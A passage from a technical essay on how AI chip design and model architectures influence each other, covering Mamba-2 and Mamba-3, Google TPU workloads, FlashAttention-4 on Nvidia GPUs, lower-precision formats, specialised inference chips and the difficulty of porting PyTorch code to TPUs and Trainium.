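where each a is a decay factor. All the decay sits in one number outside the product Cᵢ · Bⱼ. A program can therefore calculate Cᵢ · Bⱼ for every pair of tokens in a single matrix multiplication, scale each result by its decay, and multiply the resulting table by the inputs. In Mamba, each term inside Cᵢ · Bⱼ has a different decay factor, and the factors vary between channels, so no single matrix product works for the whole head.

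Mamba-2's calculation is closely related to attention. C corresponds to the queries, B to the keys and x to the values, with decay factors in place of the softmax. Done this way for a whole text, however, it would also cost as much as attention, because the table has an entry for every pair of tokens. Dao and Gu's algorithm avoids this by splitting the text into chunks:

1. It calculates the outputs within each chunk by the attention-like method, as if the state had been empty at the start of the chunk.
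2. It calculates the state at the end of each chunk, again assuming an empty start.
3. It passes the states from chunk to chunk to find the true state at the start of each one.
4. It uses those true starting states to correct the outputs.

Only the third step is still a recurrence, and it takes only 256 iterations for a text of 16,384 tokens in chunks of 64. Everything else is block matrix multiplication, which the tensor cores can do in parallel.

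Dao and Gu's new algorithm does more arithmetic than going through the same recurrence one token at a time. By the formulas of Lahoti and colleagues, it takes about 8TN² operations for a text of T tokens when the chunk length, state size and head size all equal N, compared with about 5TN² for the token-by-token method. Yet Dao and Gu measured their algorithm at 2 to 8 times the speed of Mamba's scan, and it could handle a state at least eight times as large with little slowdown. It was also faster than FlashAttention-2 from about 2,000 tokens, and six times as fast at 16,000 tokens.

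Those figures are for the central layer alone. Dao and Gu warn that a complete Mamba-2 model may still train more slowly than a transformer on texts of about 2,000 tokens, because half of a transformer's layers are dense layers, which GPUs run very efficiently.

Dao and Gu also adapted the model to the way companies train large transformers. When several GPUs share a layer, they have to exchange results. A Mamba layer needed two exchanges, while attention and dense layers need one each. They rearranged the layer in Mamba-2 so that it needs only one.

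### What Mamba-2 gave up

Dao and Gu acknowledge that the restriction slightly reduces expressive power, the range of calculations a model can represent, but the loss was barely visible on standard tests. With about 2.7 billion parameters, Mamba-2 averaged 60.2% on a set of language tasks, compared with 59.9% for Mamba and 60.2% for a strong transformer. The faster algorithm allowed a larger state, which may have more than offset the loss.

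Holding the state size fixed is a fairer test of the restriction itself, but the evidence conflicts. On a task of looking up pairs seen earlier in a text, Dao and Gu found Mamba-2 significantly better than Mamba even with states of the same size, and they weren't sure why. Lahoti and colleagues, including Dao and Gu, later described Mamba-2 as worse than Mamba when the two use equal resources for inference.

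Mamba-2 also can't do some simple tasks, such as parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The natural solution is a state that flips each time a one appears, but Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a number between zero and one, which can only shrink it. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-2 scored 0.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect, no better than guessing. The LSTM, an older and fully sequential recurrent network, can solve parity with one layer.

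Tensor cores don't explain all of these simplifications. Mamba-2 gave up the separate decay factors specifically for matrix multiplication, but Mamba had already replaced S4's complex numbers, which can represent rotations, with real ones. Lahoti and colleagues describe the successive simplifications as a search for efficiency, though they also say that complex numbers had not helped with language.

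### What Mamba-3 restored

Most new models of this type switched from Mamba to the simpler Mamba-2, according to *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a March 2026 blog post by Mamba-3's developers. They had designed Mamba-2 on the bet that training speed was the main bottleneck. By 2026, AI agents and newer training methods were generating enormous amounts of text, so inference mattered more.

Mamba-2 uses very little of a GPU's computing power during inference. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that it performs about 2.5 operations per byte moved when generating a token, while it would take about 295 to keep an H100's arithmetic units fully busy. The chip spends nearly all its time moving the model's state in and out of memory, so the designers could add arithmetic with almost no slowdown.

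Mamba-3 makes three changes to the state update. It combines the current input with the previous one, which approximates the continuous equations behind these models more accurately. It brings back complex numbers, so the state can rotate as well as shrink. In an optional version, each step feeds several sets of inputs into the state instead of one, which turns the update into a small matrix multiplication that the tensor cores can do.

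Rotation solved the parity problem, raising the score to 100. The developers didn't need to rewrite their kernels around complex arithmetic, because rotating B and C before the calculation gives the same result as rotating the state. A version of Gated DeltaNet, a rival design, also scored 100 by allowing its factors to be negative.

With four sets of inputs, the optional version does up to four times as much arithmetic per token. It still took less time than Mamba-2 per generation step on an H100, at 0.179 milliseconds against 0.203. It averaged 57.6% on language tasks, compared with 55.7% for Mamba-2 and 55.4% for a transformer. All three models had about 1.5 billion parameters. By Lahoti and colleagues' formula, the optional version's arithmetic intensity is still only about 7, so most of the chip remains idle during generation. Training has no such spare capacity, and the extra inputs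 made the training kernels about twice as slow.

The developers' timings also show how much an equal-time comparison depends on the task. On an H100, a transformer with about a billion parameters processed 128 texts of 16,384 tokens each in 12 seconds, while the basic Mamba-3, with 1.5 billion, took 16. When the models also generated 16,384 tokens for each text, the transformer took 977 seconds in total and Mamba-3 took 141.

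Mamba-3's fixed-size state still makes it worse than a transformer at retrieving some kinds of detail from earlier in a text, so its developers expect people to combine such layers with attention. It also keeps Mamba-2's restriction to one decay factor per head, and the block matrix algorithm that depends on that restriction.

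## How do chip makers build the leading method into the next chip?

Dao and Gu went from Mamba to Mamba-2 in about half a year, but chips change more slowly. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, who engineer Google's TPUs, wrote in *TPU v4* (2023) that designing, building and deploying a new machine learning supercomputer takes two years or more.

A chip maker also spends much of the money before the first sale. The design, the software and the preparation of the factory run cost the same whether it sells a thousand chips or a million. Hooker's rule that a use must last more than three years, which she takes from Jeff Dean, follows from these fixed costs. Development takes two years before that, so a company has to pick work that customers will still be doing in five years, and the safest choice is work that many customers already pay for.

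Chip makers also have a manufacturing reason to add matrix circuits, which would exist even without the transformer. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021) reports that arithmetic circuits improved much faster than wires and on-chip memory as the industry moved from 45-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips. Adding multipliers is therefore a relatively easy way to make a new chip faster, provided customers have work that keeps the multipliers busy, as matrix multiplication does.

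The market for transformers attracts even companies that are trying to replace matrix multiplication. Extropic's Z1 chip computes with random fluctuations, and the company's long-term aim is new kinds of models designed for such hardware. But its *Z1T* (2026) introduces transformer-like models for the chip, because transformers account for so much of the world's computing.

In *Vision-centric generative AI models*, Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) compared the history of AI chips with that of image-generating models. They found that new hardware came only after a type of model was established, and concluded that chip makers react to choices made elsewhere. But they also observed that GPUs supported the early image generators because the models' dense arithmetic happened to suit the chips. A timeline of release dates can't show how many designs researchers dropped because they didn't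 fit the hardware.

### What Google ran on its chips

Jouppi and colleagues bring together Google's published figures on how much of its TPU capacity went to each type of network. The figures don't all add up to 100%.

| Type of network | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (training and inference) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation models and simple dense networks | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
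| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformer | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns mix training with inference, so they can't be read as a single trend. Recurrent networks made up 29% of inference in both 2016 and 2020, while the 2% in the final column is their share of training. Companies often keep running old models after they stop training new ones of the same type, so a change of method probably appears in training first.

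The transformer's rise is still clear. It was published in 2017 and accounted for over a fifth of the work two years later. Large language models alone reached 31% of training in 2022, two years after OpenAI published GPT-3. Since a new chip takes at least two years to develop, a chip designed in response to a successful method arrives when the method is already common. Support aimed specifically at the transformer took five years, arriving with Nvidia's Hopper generation in 2022, according to Tselepi and colleagues.

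Google responded to demand most directly with a circuit called the SparseCore. Recommendation models look up rows in enormous tables, which might have one row for each word or product. These lookups take little arithmetic but a lot of scattered memory access, so large matrix units don't help. Google therefore put SparseCores, small separate processors for these lookups, on every TPU from the second version, deployed in 2017. They take up about 5% of the chip's area and power. On TPU v4, recommendation models run five to seven times as fast with SparseCores as they do with the tables in the memory of ordinary processors.

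Those numbers allow a rough estimate of how popular a method must be to earn its own circuit. Suppose the circuit makes one method five times as fast, but slows everything else by 5% because it takes space from the matrix units. If the method used a share *s* of the chip's time before, the same work now takes

s/5 + 1.05 × (1 − s)

of the original time. That is an improvement only if *s* is above about 6%. Recommendation models pass easily. Recurrent networks would have passed on their 2020 share of inference and failed on their 2022 share of training. A new method that hardly anyone runs fails however promising it is, because even an infinite speedup lowers the threshold only to about 5%.

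Jouppi and colleagues are glad they didn't build special circuits for recurrent networks, since the effort would have been of little use once the networks lost popularity. But recurrent networks still benefited from TPU v4's 128 megabytes of extra on-chip memory, which particularly suits networks with small tables and small batches. Researchers abandoned recurrent networks even though one of Google's ran 3.3 times as fast on TPU v4 as on TPU v3, while most programs ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

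Jouppi and colleagues point to the transformer's ability to process a whole input in parallel, which lets it learn from much larger datasets. This advantage is greatest on chips with thousands of arithmetic units to keep busy. The bet Google's designers made against recurrent networks turned out well partly because earlier accelerators already ran parallel methods more efficiently.

Other parts of the history are harder to explain as chips copying models. In a 2025 talk, Jouppi dated the start of the TPU project to late 2013, almost four years before the transformer. The TPU's central idea, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, came from the 1970s. Google also began designing TPU v4 two years before the GPT-3 paper, yet Jouppi and colleagues call the chip an excellent match for large language models and credit its flexible, general design. TechInsights' *Google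 Discloses TPUv4 Details* takes the three-year wait for a successor as a sign that TPU v4 could adapt to new work.

At the same time, Google's researchers were fitting models to the chip. One large recommendation model left the SparseCores idle for about a quarter of each training step, even after engineers had tuned it by hand. An automated search then redesigned the model for TPU v4, moving work between the SparseCores and the matrix units until both were busy. The redesigned model ran over 10% faster. A gain of that size had historically taken more than ten experts about half a year. When a model and a chip suit each other this well, it is hard to tell which one people changed.

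### One turn of the loop in clock cycles

Nvidia's recent GPUs are an example of the full feedback loop. One generation made an awkward step of attention a bottleneck, programmers worked around it, and Nvidia added circuits for that step to the next generation.

FlashAttention kernels split the table of attention scores into tiles small enough to stay on the chip. For a tile with 128 queries and 128 keys, each a row of 128 numbers, the two matrix multiplications (queries by keys, then softmax weights by values) take 2 × 128³ operations each, or about 8.4 million in total. Between them, softmax needs an exponential for each of the 128², or 16,384, scores.

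*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues) gives the speed of each type of circuit in one of the GPU's repeated processing units. The tensor cores do 4,096 operations per clock cycle on Hopper chips such as the H100, and 8,192 on the B200. The exponential circuits do 16 per cycle on both, and 32 on Blackwell Ultra. Dividing the number of operations by these rates gives the number of cycles. For Blackwell Ultra, this assumes that the chip multiplies 16-bit matrices as fast as the B200.

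| Chip | Matrix work | Exponentials | Total if done in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,048 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| B200 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,024 | 512 | 1,536 |

A good attention kernel calculates the softmax for one tile while the tensor cores multiply another. On Hopper, the exponentials took less time than the matrix work, so this overlap could hide them completely. On the B200, they take as long as the matrix work, and softmax includes other steps, such as finding the largest score in each row. Any delay leaves the tensor cores idle.

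Zadouri and colleagues responded by calculating some of the exponentials on the ordinary cores. They split the exponent of each power of two into a whole number and a fraction. Because of how computers store numbers, the program can handle the whole number just by shifting bits. For the fraction, it uses a short polynomial, which needs only multiplications and additions. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the special circuit, but this hardly matters because rounding the result to 16 bits introduces a much bigger error either way.

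The software computes only 10% to 25% of the exponentials, because it needs extra temporary storage and takes longer for each one. This cuts the load on the special circuits from 1,024 cycles to between 768 and 922.

FlashAttention-4 also rescales its partial results less often. Exponentials of large scores can overflow, so the kernel subtracts the largest score seen so far in each row from that row's scores. Earlier versions rescaled their partial results every time a larger score turned up. The new version does so only if the correction would exceed a factor of 256, and fixes the remaining difference at the end.

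With these changes, attention reached 1,613 trillion operations per second on a B200, or 71% of the chip's peak. That was up to 1.3 times the speed of cuDNN 9.13, Nvidia's library of neural network kernels. According to the developers' blog post, also called *FlashAttention-4*, Nvidia has since built many of the techniques into cuDNN, which now performs about as well. Anyone who uses standard attention through cuDNN gets the improvement without writing a kernel.

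Nvidia addressed the same bottleneck by doubling the rate at which Blackwell Ultra computes exponentials. According to Nvidia, the B200's tensor cores were idle between attention's two matrix multiplications until softmax finished. Nvidia also used the circuit that controls the tensor cores' memory to find the largest score.

Nvidia reports that with 8-bit numbers, the faster exponentials raised throughput by about 35% in the forward pass, which calculates a network's output. Exponentials matter more at lower precision because the matrix work gets faster and they don't. At 8 bits, the matrix work in the example takes roughly 512 cycles on a B200, but Nvidia's test shows that the chip's exponential circuits are no faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. The exponentials would therefore take twice as long as the matrix work. Doubling their speed could have doubled the speed of a perfectly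 overlapped kernel, so other steps must account for the smaller gain.

Training benefits less from Blackwell Ultra's improvement. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, needs five matrix multiplications per tile. Zadouri and colleagues estimate that these take 2,560 cycles on a B200, and the exponentials still take 1,024. The bottleneck is traffic to and from a small on-chip memory, at 3,328 cycles. The improvement therefore mainly speeds up inference, which now makes up much of customers' work.

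Programmers have kept working on the remaining delays. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) sets in advance the number to subtract from each row, and recalculates only the tiles that fail a numerical check. *MpFA* (2026) stores queries and keys in 4 bits and values in 8, and still computes some exponentials on the special circuits and the rest with a polynomial.

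### What happens to methods without softmax?

A rival method that did the same matrix work as attention but needed no softmax would take only the time in the table's matrix column for each tile. If matrix work and softmax don't overlap, attention takes 1.5 times as long as the rival on Hopper, twice as long on the B200 and 1.5 times as long on Blackwell Ultra. The B200 therefore increased the relative speed advantage of methods without softmax, and Nvidia's next chip, Blackwell Ultra, reduced it to the Hopper level.

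In this example, the rival runs no slower on Blackwell Ultra than on the B200, but it loses a speed advantage over the leading method. It might have run faster if Nvidia had used the transistors for something else, but probably only slightly, because exponential circuits are small compared with tensor cores.

Good kernels had already removed much of the rival's lead. If a kernel hides the exponentials completely, attention and its rival take the same time on all three chips. Before FlashAttention, many researchers approximated attention to speed it up. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, observes that FlashAttention calculates attention exactly at speeds competitive with the approximations. A researcher proposing an alternative now has to beat a kernel that specialists have rewritten for each new chip.

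The survey also notes that FlashAttention's advantage depends on the chip and is only modest on older GPUs. So a softmax-free method could look better than attention on one generation of hardware and worse on another, even if neither method changed. The choice of hardware matters most for short and medium-length texts. On very long texts, a method such as Mamba-2 avoids comparing every pair of tokens, and a faster exponential circuit can't make up for the work this saves.

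### Falling precision

Chip makers and researchers have also moved to lower-precision numbers together, each relying on the other's progress. A chip maker adds a format, researchers find a way to use it without ruining their models, and their success justifies an even smaller format on a later chip.

Nvidia's Volta generation, released in 2017, introduced tensor cores that multiplied 16-bit numbers. Tselepi and colleagues say Volta helped make mixed-precision training standard. In mixed precision, the program does most multiplications in 16 bits but keeps sums and other sensitive values in 32. The later Hopper generation added 8-bit formats for transformers, and Blackwell added 4-bit ones. Software followed the formats closely. The SageAttention series of low-precision attention kernels, listed by Zadouri and colleagues, went from 8-bit integers in its first version to 4-bit floating-point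 numbers on Blackwell in its third.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so simply rounding a model to 4 bits would destroy much of its information. Programmers instead divide the numbers into small blocks and store a scale factor for each, so the same 16 values can cover a narrow range in one block and a wide range in another. A similar technique in FlashAttention-3 reduced the error of 8-bit attention by a factor of 2.6, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal*. The scale factors take up space and have to reach the tensor cores at the right moment. *MpFA* fits them into gaps in the memory that holds the attention scores. Laboratories sometimes ask chip makers directly to support block scaling, as DeepSeek has done.

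Newer chips have sometimes used higher precision than older ones. Google's first TPU used 8-bit integers, but TPU v3 offered only a 16-bit format for its matrix work, and TPU v4 ran 8-bit integers no faster than 16-bit numbers. One reason is that the later chips also had to train models, which requires a wider range of values. Another, according to *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, is that developers stopped accepting the 1% loss of accuracy that could come with 8-bit numbers. Users can refuse a format that reduces quality too much, even when the chip already supports it.

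Falling precision favours methods that tolerate rounding. Using fewer bits speeds up the tensor cores, but not calculations that must stay in 32 bits on the ordinary cores. This may be a particular problem for recurrent methods, because a small rounding error in the state can carry over into thousands of later steps. A transformer has dozens of layers, so errors have fewer steps to build up over.

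### A feature that arrived before its users

Chip makers usually add support for methods that are already popular, but Nvidia added support for structured sparsity to its A100 GPU in 2020, when few people had networks that could use it. The chip doubles the speed of matrix multiplication when two in every four values are zero.

Usage figures for the sparsity feature are hard to find, but engineers' choice of benchmarks suggests that they mostly don't use it. Jouppi and colleagues compared TPU v4 with the A100's rate for dense matrices, 312 trillion operations per second, and not with the doubled rate for sparse ones. Zadouri and colleagues likewise reported their 71% as a share of the B200's dense peak; it would be about 36% of the sparse peak. Their choice is weaker evidence, because an attention kernel calculates new scores for every text and can't prepare the zeros in advance.

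The work required to use the feature is a likely explanation. A developer has to remove half the parameters in a fixed pattern, usually retrain the network to recover its quality, and then check the result. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gives the same doubling, also halves the memory, and suits any dense network. Sparsity also doesn't reduce the exponentials or most of the data movement, so the whole model speeds up by much less than a factor of two.

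Nvidia has nevertheless kept structured sparsity on the B200. Tensor cores succeeded because researchers already had plenty of dense matrix multiplication to run on them. The circuits for structured sparsity came before the models that could use them, and researchers had little reason to change their models to fit.

### Chips for one design or one model

The startup Etched is taking specialisation much further by building the structure of the transformer into a chip that does only inference. It says eight of its chips can replace more than 100 H100s, according to *这个夏天，AI 行业最极端的一笔赌注即将开牌* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

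In July 2026, Huxiu reported that Etched had over $1 billion in orders but had not delivered a product in the four years since it was founded. It planned to ship its first chips that summer. By August, the memory maker SK Hynix had invested in Etched, and the company's valuation had reached $10.3 billion (Udinmwen, 2026, *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*). The speed claim still comes from Etched itself.

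Etched depends on transformers remaining in wide use. Huxiu compares it to companies that made chips for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Those chips became worthless when the network changed its rules. The leading open models moved to a modular design, presumably mixtures of experts, while Etched was developing its first chip. A mixture of experts is still a transformer, so a chip with some flexibility could run one. Adapting to a different architecture, such as Mamba, would be much harder. Customers who had bought chips like Etched's would also have a strong reason to keep their next model a transformer.

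Taalas, a startup in Toronto, fixes even the parameters by building one trained model into the wiring of each chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that its first test chip, HC1, ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at close to 17,000 tokens per second. Taalas said this was 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, with a tenth of the power.

Most of HC1's advantage comes from not having to read the parameters from memory. A B200 needs 2 milliseconds to read a model this size at 16-bit precision, so it can produce at most 500 tokens per second for a single user. HC1 is about 34 times as fast as that limit. This comparison overstates HC1's advantage, though, because a GPU can serve many users each time it reads the parameters.

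The drawback is that a new model needs a new chip. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), the owner can change only a small add-on to the parameters. Taalas tries to make replacement cheap by changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers from one model to the next, and the company says it can prepare a new design for the factory in about two months. If so, a model no longer has to stay useful for the three years that Hooker's rule requires, because most of the design has already been paid for and can be reused in the next chip.

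Two months is still slow for some uses. Google released 43 versions of one recommendation model in five years, about one every six weeks, so each would have been out of date before its chip reached the factory. Hardwired chips make more sense for a model that a company expects to run unchanged for a year or more.

In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter, subject to regulators' approval. AMD plans to install Taalas chips alongside its own GPUs, which can still run later models. Taalas's second chip, HC2, is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters.

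## How hard is it to run an unusual method on existing chips?

Even Taalas needs about two months to prepare a chip for a new model, and most chip makers need years for a new design. A researcher who invents an operation therefore has to try it on chips designed for other work. It is usually easy to run on a GPU, which can do almost any calculation, but its speed depends largely on whether somebody has already written a good kernel for that operation or a similar one.

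Frameworks offer thousands of functions, but a typical model spends most of its running time on a few operations, such as matrix multiplication, convolution and attention. Anyone who builds a model from these can use existing hand-tuned kernels. A researcher who needs a different operation can write a kernel, have a compiler generate one, or combine existing framework functions.

### The capsule network problem

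Barham and Isard argue in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that this reliance on a few inflexible kernels slows research. They ran into the problem while working on capsule networks, a design Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017.

In an ordinary convolutional network, each unit outputs one number, such as how strongly it detects an eye. A capsule is a group of units that outputs several numbers, so it can also represent the eye's position and angle. A routing step then selects which capsules in the next layer receive the output, based on how well the capsules' predictions agree. In the convolutional version, the network slides capsules across the image and multiplies two small matrices where an ordinary convolution would multiply two numbers.

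The capsule computation ran reasonably well on CPUs, but no tuned GPU or TPU kernel fitted it. Barham and Isard tested compilers that search automatically for a fast kernel. On a plain two-dimensional convolution, a much easier case than capsules, the result was still eight times slower after an hour's search. One of the compilers, Tensor Comprehensions, did find a kernel in about 17 minutes that beat a version hand-tuned in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. At that rate, though, a researcher with twenty new kernels would wait nearly six hours before the first fast run, and might then want to change the design.

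The fastest option was to build the operation from functions already in PyTorch and TensorFlow, Google's older framework. The program had to copy and rearrange the data to fit those functions, and it wrote about a hundred times more data to memory than the calculation needed.

The roofline rule shows how much this can slow a program. Suppose an operation should do 1,000 arithmetic steps per byte of data moved, enough to use the full speed of a B200. If the program moves a hundred times as much data as it should, the arithmetic intensity falls to 10, and the chip can reach at most 3.6% of its peak. Barham and Isard call this kind of drop a "performance cliff". Two operations with similar arithmetic can differ enormously in speed because specialists have tuned only one of them.

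Tuned kernels also restrict the rest of the software. Each requires its data in one of a few fixed memory layouts, so a program that uses another layout has to keep converting its data. Barham and Isard's simplest example is giving the dimensions of a table names, such as "height" and "width", where today's frameworks mostly identify them by position. Names would make programs easier to read and reuse. But they are hard to add to a framework whose kernels depend on a fixed order, and kernel writers have little reason to support them while no major framework uses them.

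The capsule case is one example, from researchers who wanted to build a different kind of framework. It is good evidence that the software made an unusual idea slow and awkward to test, but it isn't evidence that better kernels would have let capsule networks beat their rivals.

### Moving ordinary functions to another chip

Common methods can also run into trouble. In *The Grand Illusion*, which Hooker co-wrote, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when ordinary functions move from one type of chip to another. They took the 20 most used functions in each of three frameworks and added five random ones from each tenth of the usage ranking. After exclusions, this left 63 functions for PyTorch, 65 for TensorFlow and 63 for JAX. They tested functions rather than whole models because they would have learned little from popular models about the code that less popular ideas need.

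For each function, they ran tests from the framework's own test suite on a T4, a small Nvidia GPU, and on a third-generation TPU.

| Framework | Failed at least partly on the GPU | Failed at least partly on the TPU | Slower on the TPU, among functions that ran on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Even among the 20 most used PyTorch functions, 46% failed at least partly on the TPU. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81.4% took more than ten times as long on the TPU. But JAX's developers had the TPU's compiler in mind from the start, and 91.8% of its functions ran faster on the TPU, counting one tie as faster. Since JAX did so well on the same chip, most of PyTorch's trouble must have come from its software.

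The slowdowns are weaker evidence than the failures because the tests were so small. On the GPU, 37 of the 43 PyTorch functions finished in under a millisecond, so any fixed start-up delay could make up most of the measured time. PyTorch ran on TPUs through an add-on, PyTorch/XLA, which had to compile each new piece of a program before running it. Mince and colleagues averaged three runs, but they don't describe a warm-up run or any attempt to exclude compile time.

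Their detailed timings suggest that such overheads mattered. A PyTorch function that only checks whether two tables are the same size took 0.025 milliseconds on the GPU and 7 on the TPU, a 279-fold slowdown for a task with almost no arithmetic. Summation took 24 milliseconds in PyTorch and 18 in JAX on the TPU, but 0.08 in PyTorch and 63 in JAX on the GPU. The two frameworks' tests aren't identical, but addition alone can't explain a 750-fold gap on the same chip. JAX also compiles its functions, so some of its apparent advantage on TPUs may come from slow startup on GPUs.

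A training run repeats the same operations millions of times but incurs most of this overhead only once, as Mince and colleagues acknowledge. In longer tests, the slowdown on the TPU varied. A two-dimensional convolution took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and about one and a half times as long on the TPU, while a test of a complete transformer took 14 times as long on the TPU as on the GPU.

The failure rates may overstate the difficulty somewhat. About a fifth of PyTorch's failures on the TPU happened because the chip's lower-precision numbers caused a check in the test to fail, and many neural networks tolerate that much rounding. Most of the others came from real gaps, such as missing kernels or unsupported number types.

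### PyTorch on other chips in 2026

Google and Meta have since replaced PyTorch/XLA, the earlier software for running PyTorch on TPUs, with TorchTPU, which they released as open source in October 2026. In *Introducing TorchTPU*, the TorchTPU team (2026) concede that PyTorch/XLA required intrusive changes to users' code and caused severe compile delays. It also lacked PyTorch's usual eager mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. With TorchTPU, a user can often move a model to TPUs by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the program.

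TorchTPU supports about 450 basic operators, and its developers have run the 5,000 most downloaded models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It can also be fast. Google reports up to 52% utilisation when training the mainstream language model Qwen3-8B, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). That is slightly above the range that Pedersen and colleagues consider healthy for GPU clusters.

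Amazon made a similar change for Trainium, its own accelerator. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Bshara, Hundt and colleagues, 2026) describes software that treats the chip as a standard PyTorch device. Amazon scheduled the software's public beta for the same conference in October. Getting good performance may still take a lot of work. The speech technology company Deepgram reported gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning, according to *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026).

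AMD's GPUs were already close to Nvidia's in compatibility. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports compiling 77,291 PyTorch models on chips from several makers. Nvidia's and AMD's chips had the fewest problems, while Huawei's chips and Apple's Macs had notably more. On the Nvidia and AMD chips, all 22 failures due to unsupported operations involved complex numbers. The missing support for complex numbers affects some unusual methods more than mainstream ones, although Mamba-3's kernels work around it.

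Compatibility tests tend to favour popular designs. A separate paper, also titled *TorchTPU* (2026), describes Google's ongoing tests of about 5,000 Hugging Face models, including at least one from each of more than 500 families. A language model passes if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays within 10% of the baseline. These tests thoroughly check whether existing models run, but they don't include a new method until somebody has made it work. Repeating the 2023 function tests on the new software would give better evidence of how well it runs unusual code.

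### Where unusual programs still get stuck

Programs whose data changes size remain a problem on several accelerators. Mince and colleagues point to data pruning, which saves work by removing unhelpful examples from each batch. If the software requires every batch to be the same size, the programmer has to fill the gaps with zeros, and the chip does as much work as before.

TPUs and Trainium still have versions of this restriction. Trainium's compiled mode recompiles for every new input size, so Amazon and Hugging Face recommend padding inputs to a fixed size, according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026). *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, April 2026) lists fewer recompilations among the team's main goals for the TPU.

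Lukyanenko (2026), in *From CUDA and JAX to TorchTPU*, describes one such move in detail. His program solves a puzzle similar to a Rubik's cube. A small transformer estimates how far each position is from the solution, and a search keeps only the most promising positions. He had AI coding agents do the programming and measurements.

Before training would run on TPUs, the agents had to remove four GPU programming habits from the code, including two ways of selecting items from a table that produce results of unpredictable size. The first working TPU version took 234.8 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 142.7 on an Nvidia A100. The first version of the search was 5.7 times slower than the same search in JAX.

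Much of the training time went to attention. The TPU did large matrix multiplications at 361 trillion operations per second, but attention at only 3 trillion. The model's sequences were just 51 tokens long and its attention heads were 32 numbers wide, so the matrices in attention filled only a small part of the TPU's 128-by-128 matrix unit. Basile and colleagues report a milder mismatch in many larger models, which use heads of 64 numbers although current TPUs work best with 128 or 256.

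After the agents rewrote attention and switched on a mode that merges small operations, training took 132 seconds, slightly less than on the A100. Lukyanenko compared four TPU chips with one A100, so this doesn't mean that the chips are equally fast. The search ended up 25% faster than the JAX version on the same TPU machine. The largest obstacles were in the software, and the agents could remove them.

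A program moved to another chip can also produce wrong results without an error message. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026) examines such cases and observes that research code rarely comes with tests. Small numerical differences between chips are normal, so they don't show whether a program is wrong. Someone moving a well-known model can compare its results with published scores, but the inventor of a new method may not know whether disappointing results come from the idea or from a faulty port.

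### Who can afford to leave CUDA?

Shan, Ibarra and colleagues write in *The Iron(wood) Throne* (2026) that Nvidia's software and large developer community have historically protected it from competitors. CUDA programs run only on Nvidia's chips, so a customer who switches to another chip has to replace any custom kernels and retrain the people who write them. Even so, large customers are now buying TPUs. In a test with Qwen 3.5 397B, Google's latest TPU delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300.

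At that ratio, the same work costs a third less. A company that spends $100 million a year running such a model would save about $33 million, enough to pay a large team of engineers to rewrite its software. A university group that spends $30,000 would save $10,000, which would pay an engineer for only a few weeks.

Customers who run a popular model also don't have to do all the rewriting themselves. TPUs needed a new attention kernel to work with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The developers found the kernel hard to fit to the chip, but now everyone who uses vLLM on TPUs benefits from it.

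An unusual operation rarely gets such help. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, the kernel layer remains specific to TPUs even with TorchTPU. Amazon's Trainium also has its own kernel language. A researcher with a new operation may therefore need to write separate kernels for Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Better frameworks have made customers less dependent on one chip maker, but they mainly help people whose methods are already popular.

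### Kernel languages and FlexAttention

New programming languages make kernels easier to write. In Triton, the best known, a programmer describes what to do with a block of numbers, and the compiler handles most of the details, such as dividing the work among the processing lanes. This helps with methods quite different from attention, such as Mamba-2, for which Dao and Gu wrote kernels in Triton.

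Triton can also make code more portable. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that Triton kernels generated by PyTorch's compiler passed about 94.5% of operator tests on Meta's own accelerator. Most of the failures came from limits of the chip. But the tests were drawn from ten of Meta's internal models, so the figure may be lower for operations that Meta doesn't use.

FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool, shows how much speed this flexibility can cost. It lets a researcher create a new kind of attention in a few lines of Python, as long as the new version differs from the standard one in two respects:

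- The researcher can change each score before the softmax, for instance by lowering it as the distance between two tokens grows.
- The researcher can leave out some pairs of tokens, for instance by letting each token see only its recent neighbours.

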